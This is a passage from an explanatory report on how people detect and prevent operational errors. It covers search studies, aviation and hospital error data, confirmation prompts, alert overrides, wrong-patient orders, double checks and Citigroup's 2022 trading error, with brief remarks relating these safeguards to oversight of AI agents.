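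Data on much rarer targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of the players' searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The last two rows below use detection rates from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap in detection may reflect how easy they were to see.

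| Who was searching | How often the target appeared | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools | 50 percent | 7 percent |
| Volunteers looking for tools | 10 percent | 16 percent |
| Volunteers looking for tools | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Radiologists in an experiment | 50 percent | 12 percent |
| Radiologists at work | About 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Game players | More than 1 percent | 8 percent |
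| Game players | Less than 0.15 percent | 73 percent |

None of these people were reading commands, so the rates do not apply directly. But a live database in the wrong window is probably rarer than a cancer in a screening clinic, and the administrator is usually not looking for it. Wolfe describes an experiment that tested whether people notice things they are not looking for. He and his colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to search it for small white lumps. Only four reported the gorilla.

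The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. Newly trained airport screeners responded similarly when they searched five sets of bags, only the fourth of which had many weapons. Their detection improved in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

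Mixing a few known targets into ordinary work can also help, but the benefit seems to be narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), volunteers searched for two kinds of rare letter and improved most on the kind the researchers had planted more often. If training on commands works the same way, staff who practise spotting deletions aimed at the wrong server may get better at spotting those, but still overlook a restore that overwrites live data with an old backup.

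## How often people catch their own errors

People who miss signs of danger before acting can still notice the error afterwards. GitLab's engineer realised within a second or two that he was deleting data on the wrong server. Cloudflare's engineers took much longer, even after they had received alerts that the service was failing. How soon people notice depends partly on the type of error and partly on whether its effects are visible.

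### Four ways to notice an error

The psychologist Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they had found it. Her paper *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) draws on nearly 600 of these slips, lapses and mistakes. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain the ways of noticing that she identified:

- The action feels wrong. A typist can know that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen.
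- The outcome looks wrong. The result differs from what the person expected, or it matches an error they know they tend to make, such as writing last year's date in January.
- Something blocks the action. A person who has picked the wrong key cannot open the door.
- Someone else notices.

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives the share of errors caught in each way. People caught 39.5 percent from the outcome, 11.2 percent from the action itself and 7.6 percent because something blocked them. Another person pointed out 15.6 percent. The rest were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people usually notice a lapse when something reminds them of what they had meant to do.

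An action feels wrong only if it departs from what the person intended, so people can catch slips this way but not mistakes. To catch a mistake from its outcome, they must expect a particular result, be able to see the actual result, be watching for it, and connect the surprise with their own action. At Cloudflare nothing was visible at first, and at Cambridge the staff blamed the error pages on a surge in load.

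Forgotten steps are often harder to notice because they produce no result to check. An administrator who forgets to make a backup sees no error message and may not remember the backup until someone needs it.

People also settle for a partial match between what they expect and what they see. Alexander describes a 1981 study in which 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulated supertanker control room and made 86 errors. They tended to act on evidence that fitted their first idea of the fault, without looking for evidence against it.

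A newcomer may not share that first idea. *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) quotes a report from a Swedish ward where a patient's blood oxygen had fallen to 74 percent. Staff tested the patient several times during the day. The nurse starting the evening shift found that the patient was connected to air instead of oxygen.

Blavier and colleagues cite 1997 experiments in which observers detected only about 30 percent of an operator's errors, and found mistakes more easily than slips. A likely reason is that an observer can judge whether a plan makes sense but cannot see what the operator meant to do.

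### Detection rates at the three levels

SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024) gives the average rates at which people detect their own errors, and the lower rates at which they also correct them, at each of Rasmussen's levels. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Level | Share of all errors | Detected | Detected and corrected | Left uncorrected, per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
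| Skill-based | 61 percent | 86 percent | About 70 percent | 18 |
| Rule-based | 27 percent | 73 percent | About 50 percent | 14 |
| Knowledge-based | 11 percent | 70 percent | About 25 percent | 8 |

To get the last column, we multiply each level's share by the proportion that people fail to correct:

61 × 0.30 + 27 × 0.50 + 11 × 0.75 = 18.3 + 13.5 + 8.25 ≈ 40

So people leave about 40 of every 100 errors uncorrected. The detection rates imply that they never notice about 19 of these, and notice the other 21 or so without correcting them. Knowledge-based errors are only 11 percent of all errors but about a fifth of the uncorrected ones.

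These figures are less well supported than they look. Alexander traces the 86 percent to Reason's *Human Error*, where Reason averaged the results of three studies by Allwood (1984), Bagnara and colleagues (1987) and Rizzo and colleagues (1987). The 73 and 70 percent probably have the same origin. SKYbrary gives no specific source for the correction rates, so the 40 percent is best read as an illustration.

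In Allwood's study, 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a step but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a method, and 69 percent of their errors overall. They also seemed to have trouble noticing steps they had skipped. Alexander points out that the average for skill-based errors does not show this difference because it combines slips with lapses.

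Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people solve problems with a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 of them, or 86 percent. The share they missed of each type of error depended heavily on the task. In one set of tasks, they missed 16 percent of slips and lapses, 14 percent of rule-based mistakes and 18 percent of knowledge-based mistakes. In the other set, they missed 5, 6 and 32 percent, respectively.

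The same experiment suggests why people correct so few of the knowledge-based errors they detect. People usually recognised a slip suddenly and knew what they had done. With knowledge-based mistakes, they more often noticed an odd result without knowing its cause. Blavier and colleagues distinguish between detecting an error, identifying it and recovering from it, and a person can manage one step but fail at the next. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that even a detected mistake "can be a matter of debate", because it is not always obvious what the right plan would have been.

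Participants in both experiments worked at their own pace on tasks where an error did no lasting harm. An operator, however, may catch an error too late to undo it. For example, a trader who notices that his order is too large may no longer be able to cancel all of it.

### Errors in the cockpit

Alexander wanted to know whether the laboratory results held for trained people doing dangerous work. Her thesis, which seems to be the basis of her 2000 paper with Nadine Sarter, uses reports from the confidential NASA scheme that Jones and Endsley also used. She reviewed 1,091 reports about airline flights and kept 245 that described an unintended error by the crew and explained how someone found it.

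Where Alexander could tell who had detected an error, it was an air traffic controller in 53 percent of cases, the pilot who made the error in 24 percent, the other pilot in 19 percent and other ground staff in the rest. Only a fifth of the errors were slips. Alexander thinks that pilots correct most slips before they lead to anything worth reporting.

Controllers may not be the best at catching errors, despite their large share. Pilots who report an incident within ten days can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, so they have most reason to report errors that a controller has already seen. Controllers are also better placed to notice some errors. A pilot who mishears an instruction and does exactly what they heard has no reason to suspect an error, but the controller knows both the instruction and what the aircraft is doing.

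When somebody in the cockpit found the error, it was most often through a routine check (31 percent). Alarms accounted for 13 percent of these detections, and systems that refused an input for 4 percent. For lapses, the share found by routine checks was higher, at nearly half. A scheduled check works even when nothing has prompted the pilot to look, as is usual after a forgotten step.

Contrary to expectations, pilots had caught 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors themselves but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that people working out an unfamiliar problem feel unsure and look for signs that their solution has worked, while people applying a familiar rule feel confident and don't look. This fits Reason's idea of errors that are "strong but wrong", but the numbers are small.

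These reports include only errors that came to light, so we can't tell from them how many went unnoticed. Observers can get closer to that figure by sitting in the cockpit on ordinary flights. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises such observations from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. The airlines promised the crews confidentiality, because pilots who feared consequences would have followed procedures strictly while someone was watching.

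The observers saw at least one error on about 80 percent of flights, and an average of about three per flight. Crews missed or did not respond to roughly 45 percent of the errors. They mismanaged about 25 percent, meaning that the error led to another error or put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. That is about three mismanaged errors for every four flights.

The 45 percent includes errors that the crew noticed and left alone, perhaps because they thought them harmless, so it does not measure how often crews failed to detect an error. The archive also counts deliberate shortcuts as errors, and a pilot who skips a step on purpose has nothing to detect. Since crews mismanaged only 25 errors in 100, at least 20 of the 45 that got no response led to nothing worse.

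Some types of error cause trouble more often than others. Departures from procedure, such as a missed checklist item, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Errors in handling the aircraft, including wrong settings, made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of the mismanaged ones.

Thomas and Petrilli (2004), in *Error Management Training*, cite similar audits in which crews left up to half of their errors undetected, and note that the vast majority of errors on airline flights do no harm. They also interviewed 14 experienced instructors and check captains about how they catch errors. The pilots described keeping a mental picture of how the flight should be going and looking for departures from it. They said they expected to make errors, watched each other's work and paid attention when they felt uncomfortable. These are the pilots' own accounts,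 and the study did not test whether pilots who work this way catch more errors.

### Medication errors in hospitals

The lowest detection rates come from hospitals. In a 1962 study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving drugs, none of which the nurses noticed. The investigators estimated from this that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year in which staff filed 36 reports. The definition of an error was strict enough to include a dose given half an hour late, but more than a third of the errors were doses that the patient never received, and 18 percent were drugs that no doctor had ordered for that patient.

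Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, studied prescribing at an Australian children's hospital. Independent pharmacists reviewed the records of 35,260 drug orders for errors and for signs that staff had detected them. They found such signs for 9.3 percent of the errors when wards used paper charts, 15.4 percent in the first 70 days after wards switched to an electronic system, and 17.3 percent a year later.

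These percentages include errors caught by any member of staff, not only by the doctor who wrote the order. They leave out errors that someone corrected without leaving a note. The electronic system may have helped staff notice errors, or it may just have kept a better record of their corrections.

The undetected errors were not all trivial. The pharmacists judged that 27 percent of the errors could have caused harm that needed treatment, or worse. A panel later found evidence of actual harm in 21 patients. It may have missed some harm because it had to rely on the same records, and staff who have not noticed an error rarely order the tests that would reveal its effects.

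Whether someone stops a medication error before it reaches the patient depends a great deal on when the error happens. Cottell and colleagues analysed 775 incident reports from Swedish hospitals and found that staff had stopped 59 percent of the prescribing errors before the drug reached the patient, but only 14 percent of the errors in giving drugs. A pharmacist or nurse can still question a prescription after a doctor writes it. The nurse who gives the drug is usually the last member of staff to handle it, so the next person to notice an error may be the patient. In one report, a doctor had prescribed a weekly dose to be taken daily, and the patient realised this only after swallowing the pills.

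Nurses filed most of the reports, but the study does not show who intercepted each error. The percentages also cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods count different errors. Suppose an administrator makes 100 errors in a year. She notices 60 and fixes 55 of those so quickly that they leave no trace. Colleagues notice another ten, and nobody notices the other 30. She and her colleagues later fix the remaining 15 errors they noticed, but write a note about only five.

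| Method | Errors it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | The 70 that someone noticed | She caught 86 percent herself |
| Observer who sees everything | All 100 | She caught 60 percent herself |
| Audit of the records | The 45 that left a trace | Staff caught 11 percent |

The administrator is equally careful in all three rows. Diaries overstate how often people catch their own errors, because nobody can write down an error they never learned about. Audits understate it, because the errors people fixed fastest are no longer in the records. Incident reports such as the pilots' over-represent errors that someone in authority saw. An observer avoids most of these problems but cannot see intentions, and so may miss a slip that looks like a reasonable action or count a deliberate choice as an error. Researchers who measure how often AI agents notice the damage they have done must also choose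 which errors to count.

Some of the disagreement is real, however, because errors are much easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others. Someone who queries a database and gets a strange answer has an immediate reason to look for an error. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may see no change in the patient, and in the 1962 study staff attributed complications to the illness or a reaction to the drug. Similarly, an administrator who deletes the wrong database often sees nothing that points to the mistake.

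## Confirmation prompts, clinical alerts and double checks

An administrator who deletes the wrong database often sees nothing wrong afterwards. Many programs therefore show a warning or a question such as "Are you sure?" and run the command only after the user confirms. Some organisations also have a second person check the action. Much of the evidence on both safeguards comes from hospitals, where staff order and give large numbers of drugs, and computers record the orders.

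### Why people click through warnings

Someone who has just made a slip usually still believes they are carrying out their plan. GitLab's engineer thought he was on the standby server when he ran his deletion on the live one. If the computer had required him to confirm that he wanted to empty the directory, he would probably have done so, because that was his plan. A prompt that showed the server's name would have given him a chance to notice the error, but only if he read it.

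Prompts do even less to prevent mistakes. Cloudflare's engineers meant to delete the old credentials, so a prompt that correctly named them would only have confirmed what the engineers already believed.

People also stop reading messages they have seen many times. Psychologists call this habituation, which means responding less to something as it is repeated. In an experiment reported in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It declined less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded fewer and fewer warnings over three weeks, again with a smaller decline when the appearance varied.

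Clicking through a warning is also usually the right choice, because most warnings about rare dangers are false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a warning appears for nine of those ten but also for 1 percent of the safe commands. The operator will see about 109 warnings, 100 of them false. An operator who dismisses them all without reading will be right about 92 percent of them, but will run all ten dangerous commands. The same arithmetic applies to prompts to approve an AI agent's commands. A long list of warnings is no harder to dismiss than a short one. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings about a single order.

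### Overrides of drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes, many hospital systems show an alert. It is usually a soft block, a warning that the doctor can override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90 percent.

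In two Saudi hospitals, the clinical decision support system produced 323 medication alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95 percent of all alerts, and in more than a third of cases they gave no reason.

Doctors can have a high override rate without ignoring real dangers. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68 percent of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share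 of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3 percent to over 90 percent. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Clinicians and researchers often blame overrides on "alert fatigue", the idea that too many irrelevant alerts lead people to disregard even the relevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They argue that if fatigue were the cause, people would override all kinds of alert at similar rates. But in one hospital study, clinicians overrode drug-interaction alerts less often than some other types, though more of those overrides were inappropriate. They may have misjudged the danger, or the alerts may have explained it badly. If so, making the danger clearer might help more than showing fewer alerts.

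Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. Few studies provide such direct evidence. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on self-reports and did not follow the nurses over time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference.

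Hospitals can also make some alerts impossible to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent, and reminders stopped only 1 percent (517 of 52,146). The hospital had assigned the levels partly by severity, so doctors may have had better reasons to heed the mandatory alerts. Even so, the reminders stopped very few prescriptions while adding to the clutter on the screen.

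### Orders placed for the wrong patient

A doctor who enters an order in the wrong patient's record makes much the same error as an administrator who types a command into the wrong window. Hospitals used to know very little about how often doctors made this error. Voluntary reports suggested about nine cases a year at an average hospital.

Jason Adelman and colleagues found a way to count wrong-patient orders automatically. Their "retract-and-reorder" measure searches the ordering system's records for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. To test the measure, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170, or 76 percent, were wrong-patient orders. They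 estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That was 58 for every 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, and one in six clinicians had placed at least one.

Earlier surveys and focus groups had suggested that people were clicking on the neighbouring name in a list. The researchers phoned clinicians soon after the errors to ask what had happened. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that these misclicks explained only 11 percent of the errors, while interruptions explained 81 percent.

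The measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes, so it misses errors that reached the patient. It also doesn't record what made the clinician notice. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 studies of automated searches and found very little on that question. Some physicians said they had spotted the error when they reread the order after signing it.

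Adelman and colleagues next tested two prompts in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions from December 2010 to June 2011. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the screen. A third group had no prompt.

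The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 28 percent), and retyping reduced them by 40 percent (29 to 50 percent).

The true effect on wrong-patient orders may be larger, because about a quarter of the events the measure flags are false alarms, which a prompt about identity would probably not affect. Of every 100 events flagged without a prompt, about 76 are real errors. If retyping cuts the total to 60 and the 24 false alarms remain, real errors fall from 76 to 36, or by about 53 percent. The same calculation gives about 21 percent for the click. The measure could also overstate the effect, because clinicians who have just typed a patient's details may feel surer of themselves and be slower to notice a remaining error, and the measure misses errors that are noticed too late.

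Retyping probably works better than clicking because it is harder to do without thinking about who the patient is. Another hospital tried a similar prompt in its emergency department, and some clinicians there said they realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. But Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, point out that the prompt left the top of the patient's record visible behind it. A clinician in a hurry could copy the initials and year of birth from there and pass the check while still ordering for the wrong patient.

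Adelman's group and other researchers also used the measure to test different changes, some of which do not interrupt the clinician at all.

| Change to the ordering system | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient | Randomised trial | Odds 16 percent lower |
| Retype initials, sex and age | Same randomised trial | Odds 40 percent lower |
| Retype initials and year of birth | Before and after, one emergency department | 35 percent fewer errors |
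| Confirm after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, five emergency departments | 30 percent fewer errors |
| Give newborns more distinct temporary names | Before and after, one intensive care unit | Odds 36 percent lower |
| Allow one open record instead of up to four | Randomised trial | No reduction |

The before-and-after results are weaker evidence than the trials, because something else may have changed at the same time. The 35 percent fall, for example, was from about six errors a week to four, over only eight weeks.

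The newborns' names posed a problem like GitLab's, where the names of the live and standby servers differed by one digit. Hospitals often gave babies names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson" until their parents chose one. According to Columbia University, one unit added the mother's first name instead, to make "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". Photographs can also help. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The photographs took clinicians no extra time and added no alert for them to tire of.

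The last row of the table shows the risk of trusting intuition. Experts had advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one record at a time, and an American federal safety guide recommended this in 2016. Spector and colleagues describe a later trial, with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, which found that the restriction did not reduce errors.

### What the prompts cost

Lombardi and colleagues report that retyping added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in Adelman's trial. At their own hospital it added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system better. According to a calculation in NEJM Journal Watch, the prompt with the 2.5-second delay used 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented.

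Whether that time is well spent depends on what would have happened without the prompt. Clinicians caught the errors in these counts themselves within minutes, so preventing one mostly saves the trouble of correcting it. The larger benefit comes from preventing errors that nobody would have caught. According to Spector and colleagues, near misses happen up to 100 times as often as errors that reach a patient. If a prompt prevents both kinds in the same proportion, preventing one error that would have reached a patient could take as much as 150 hours. That could still be worthwhile for an order that might kill someone, but it almost certainly isn't for a routine blood test.

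### Typing a name before deleting something

GitHub uses the same idea for deletions, making users type a project's name before they can delete it. After its accident in 2019, the University of Cambridge introduced a similar step for restoring backups. In the hospital trial, typing an identity prevented more errors than clicking to confirm one, which indirectly supports this practice.

Asking users to type a name might work better or worse than the hospital prompt. Clinicians in the trial saw the prompt every time they opened the order screen, so they could easily get used to it. Administrators seldom delete a live database, so a prompt to confirm the deletion should be less familiar and hold their attention better. But software often prints the required name just above the box, so users can copy it without thinking, much as the clinicians could read the initials from the top of the record.

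The benefit also depends on the type of error. If GitLab's engineer had needed to type the name of the server he meant to change, with no name on the screen to copy, he would presumably have typed "db2". Because he was on db1, the computer could have blocked the command and alerted him to his mistake. Typing the name would not help an administrator who deletes a database believing that nobody uses it, because the administrator would type the right name and still lose the yearly tax report. A list of the programs that had recently read the database would be more useful there.

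### Checks by a second person

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, because a second person can question the plan as well as the target. The benefit should depend on whether the second nurse works independently. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the patient, drug and dose from the original prescription before comparing results with the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 milligrams for Mr Jones, can you check it?"

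Suppose two nurses each miss one error in ten. If they check independently and find different errors hard to spot, together they miss about one in a hundred. If the second nurse accepts the first one's reading, they still miss one in ten, despite using two people's time. The same reasoning applies when one AI model reviews another's commands.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how they did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

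Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but almost never independently:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0 percent |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5 percent |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5 percent |

For these doses, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, which provide almost no evidence about whether independent checks work. Its results therefore apply to primed checks, which took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

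When the check was optional, however, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those. Perhaps nurses take a check more seriously when they have asked for it themselves, or ask for one when something about the dose bothers them. More careful nurses may also ask for more checks, and they would have made fewer errors anyway. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

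*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that two people checking do better than one. It rated only three of the studies as good. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

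Some nurses skip the double check or do only part of it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also skipped checks when they thought the risk was low. Even when both nurses take part, each may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may not want to question a senior one's work. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation in which staff preparing an opioid typically completed only one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was the dose, which 48 percent checked.

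Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly where the risk is high, and provide enough staff to do it properly. Administrators could do something similar with little effort. They could ask a colleague "Which server is this?" instead of "I'm on the standby, right?", so that the colleague has to look without being told what to expect.

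## Fat-finger trading errors and pre-trade limits

Banks send far too many orders to stock exchanges for a colleague to check each one, so computers do most of the checking. They look in particular for fat-finger errors, which are orders with the wrong size or price because someone mistyped a number or put it in the wrong place. The checks that run before an order leaves the firm are called pre-trade controls. They include soft blocks, which the trader can override, and hard blocks, which the trader cannot.

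In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage ran into both kinds within a minute, and still sent out orders worth more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of about £62 million. Their accounts, both titled *Final Notice* (2024), trace the order through each control in turn.

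### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

That morning, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on an index of world shares. The firm would lose money on the trade if those shares fell, so a trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares, a group of stocks traded together. The trader wanted to sell $58 million worth first.

A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was not working. At 08:54 the trader therefore entered the order directly into the firm's order system, which had two fields for its size. One was for the value in dollars and the other for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the second. A unit cost $7,684.40, so the basket was worth:

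58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators put it at $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks in 13 countries.

This was a slip, and the trader did check for one. Another field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price, which would have been the true value. But the price feed was down, so the system used −1 instead. The trader saw −58,000,000, the expected figure except for the minus sign, which may not look odd on a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

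At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible at once. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all", without scrolling down. An order for $58 million would have been below the firm's soft limits on value, so the length of the list was a sign that something was wrong. But traders were used to this window. Eighteen months earlier, another trader on the desk had closed it when it showed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that the window appeared frequently because of problems with prices and market data.

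Sixty-five of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. There were more blocks than stopped orders presumably because seven orders broke two limits each. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion.

This could be due to a habit of clicking through or to the earlier check. Someone who has just seen the expected value on the screen has little reason to read it again.

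The orders went to a second system, which rejected seven because of missing data or closed markets. It passed the other 284 to an algorithm that sells each stock gradually over the day, in proportion to its usual trading volume at each hour. Selling began at 08:56:40.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
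| Passed on after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the second system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk-monitoring program to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on shares rising, but it showed a bet of $800 million on shares falling, and that figure was growing quickly. The trader returned to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after selling began. The firm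 lost $48 million.

The slow algorithm probably did more than any warning to keep that loss down. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. A limit on how quickly the system could send orders also seems to have caused most of the suspensions. Amazon similarly slowed down its tool for removing servers after its 2017 outage.

### Why the monitoring teams did not warn the trader

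Citigroup had two teams watching for faulty orders while they were being executed. The first team's staff were on leave that day. At 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, they had handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. In the first six seconds of selling, 284 alerts appeared on that desk's screen, one for each order above $25 million. The person covering did not pass them on.

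Staff on the desk noticed that the market was falling but, like the staff at Cambridge, looked for the cause in the wrong place. They phoned other trading desks and searched the news, and at first did not connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders the system had suspended for going out too fast, so the incident looked far smaller than it was. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

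The person who made the error also found it, while looking for something else. The monitoring teams had more information earlier, but nobody on them knew how large the order should have been.

### What each limit could catch

Pre-trade controls differ in what they measure, and an order can be absurd by one measure and ordinary by another. Citigroup's controls covered five:

- Total value is the value of all the orders in a basket together. The London desk had a soft block at $100 million and no hard block. The basket triggered the soft block, but without price data the warning could not give the total, and it was at the bottom of the list.
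- Value per stock had a soft block at $50 million and a hard block at $2 billion.
- The number of shares in each stock had a hard block at 200 million.
- Share of daily volume compares an order with the number of shares in that company that people trade on an average day. The soft block was at 30 percent. There was a hard block at 95 percent, but it covered only orders that bypassed the firm's algorithms.
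- A price band rejects orders at prices too far from the market's. The order system had no hard block of this kind. The second system suspended selling in any stock whose price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived.

The hard block on value per stock stopped more than half of the money, but it let most of the orders through. The reason is in the average:

$444 billion ÷ 349 stocks ≈ $1.27 billion per stock

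If the $444 billion basket had been divided equally among its 349 orders, each would have been about $1.27 billion and passed the $2 billion limit. The limit caught some orders only because the index gives more weight to larger companies, and a stock had to make up more than about 0.45 percent of the basket to exceed it. The 58 orders that the hard blocks stopped averaged $4.3 billion each, and the 291 that passed averaged about $670 million.

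The limit was also very loose for the trader's task. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the limit was roughly 12,000 times the average order. Three days after the accident, Citigroup cut it to $250 million. The lower limit would have helped a great deal, but a per-stock limit lets the total grow with the number of stocks, so 291 orders of just under $250 million each, almost $73 billion in all, could still have passed.

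A limit on the basket's total value does not have this weakness. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size, so the same limit in London would have cancelled all of it before any share was sold. According to the FCA, the 95 percent limit on daily volume would also have done this if it had applied to these orders. Citigroup added both limits in London on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the accident.

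Even the basket limit would let serious errors through. If the trader had used the right field but typed one zero too many, the order would have been for $580 million. That is below the $4 billion limit, so only soft blocks would have applied. A firm has to set a hard block above its largest genuine order, and any mistaken order below the block can pass. A limit based on a stock's daily trading volume is more adaptable because it is automatically stricter for rarely traded stocks.

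A limit that is loosened temporarily can also stay loose because nobody reviews it. Until March 2020, the second system suspended selling in a stock after its price moved 5 percent. Staff raised the figure to 15 percent when the pandemic made markets unstable, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. On 2 May the system suspended only eight orders. The higher threshold began as a reasonable response to unusual markets, but it was a latent condition in Reason's sense.

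### Price and quantity swapped at Mizuho

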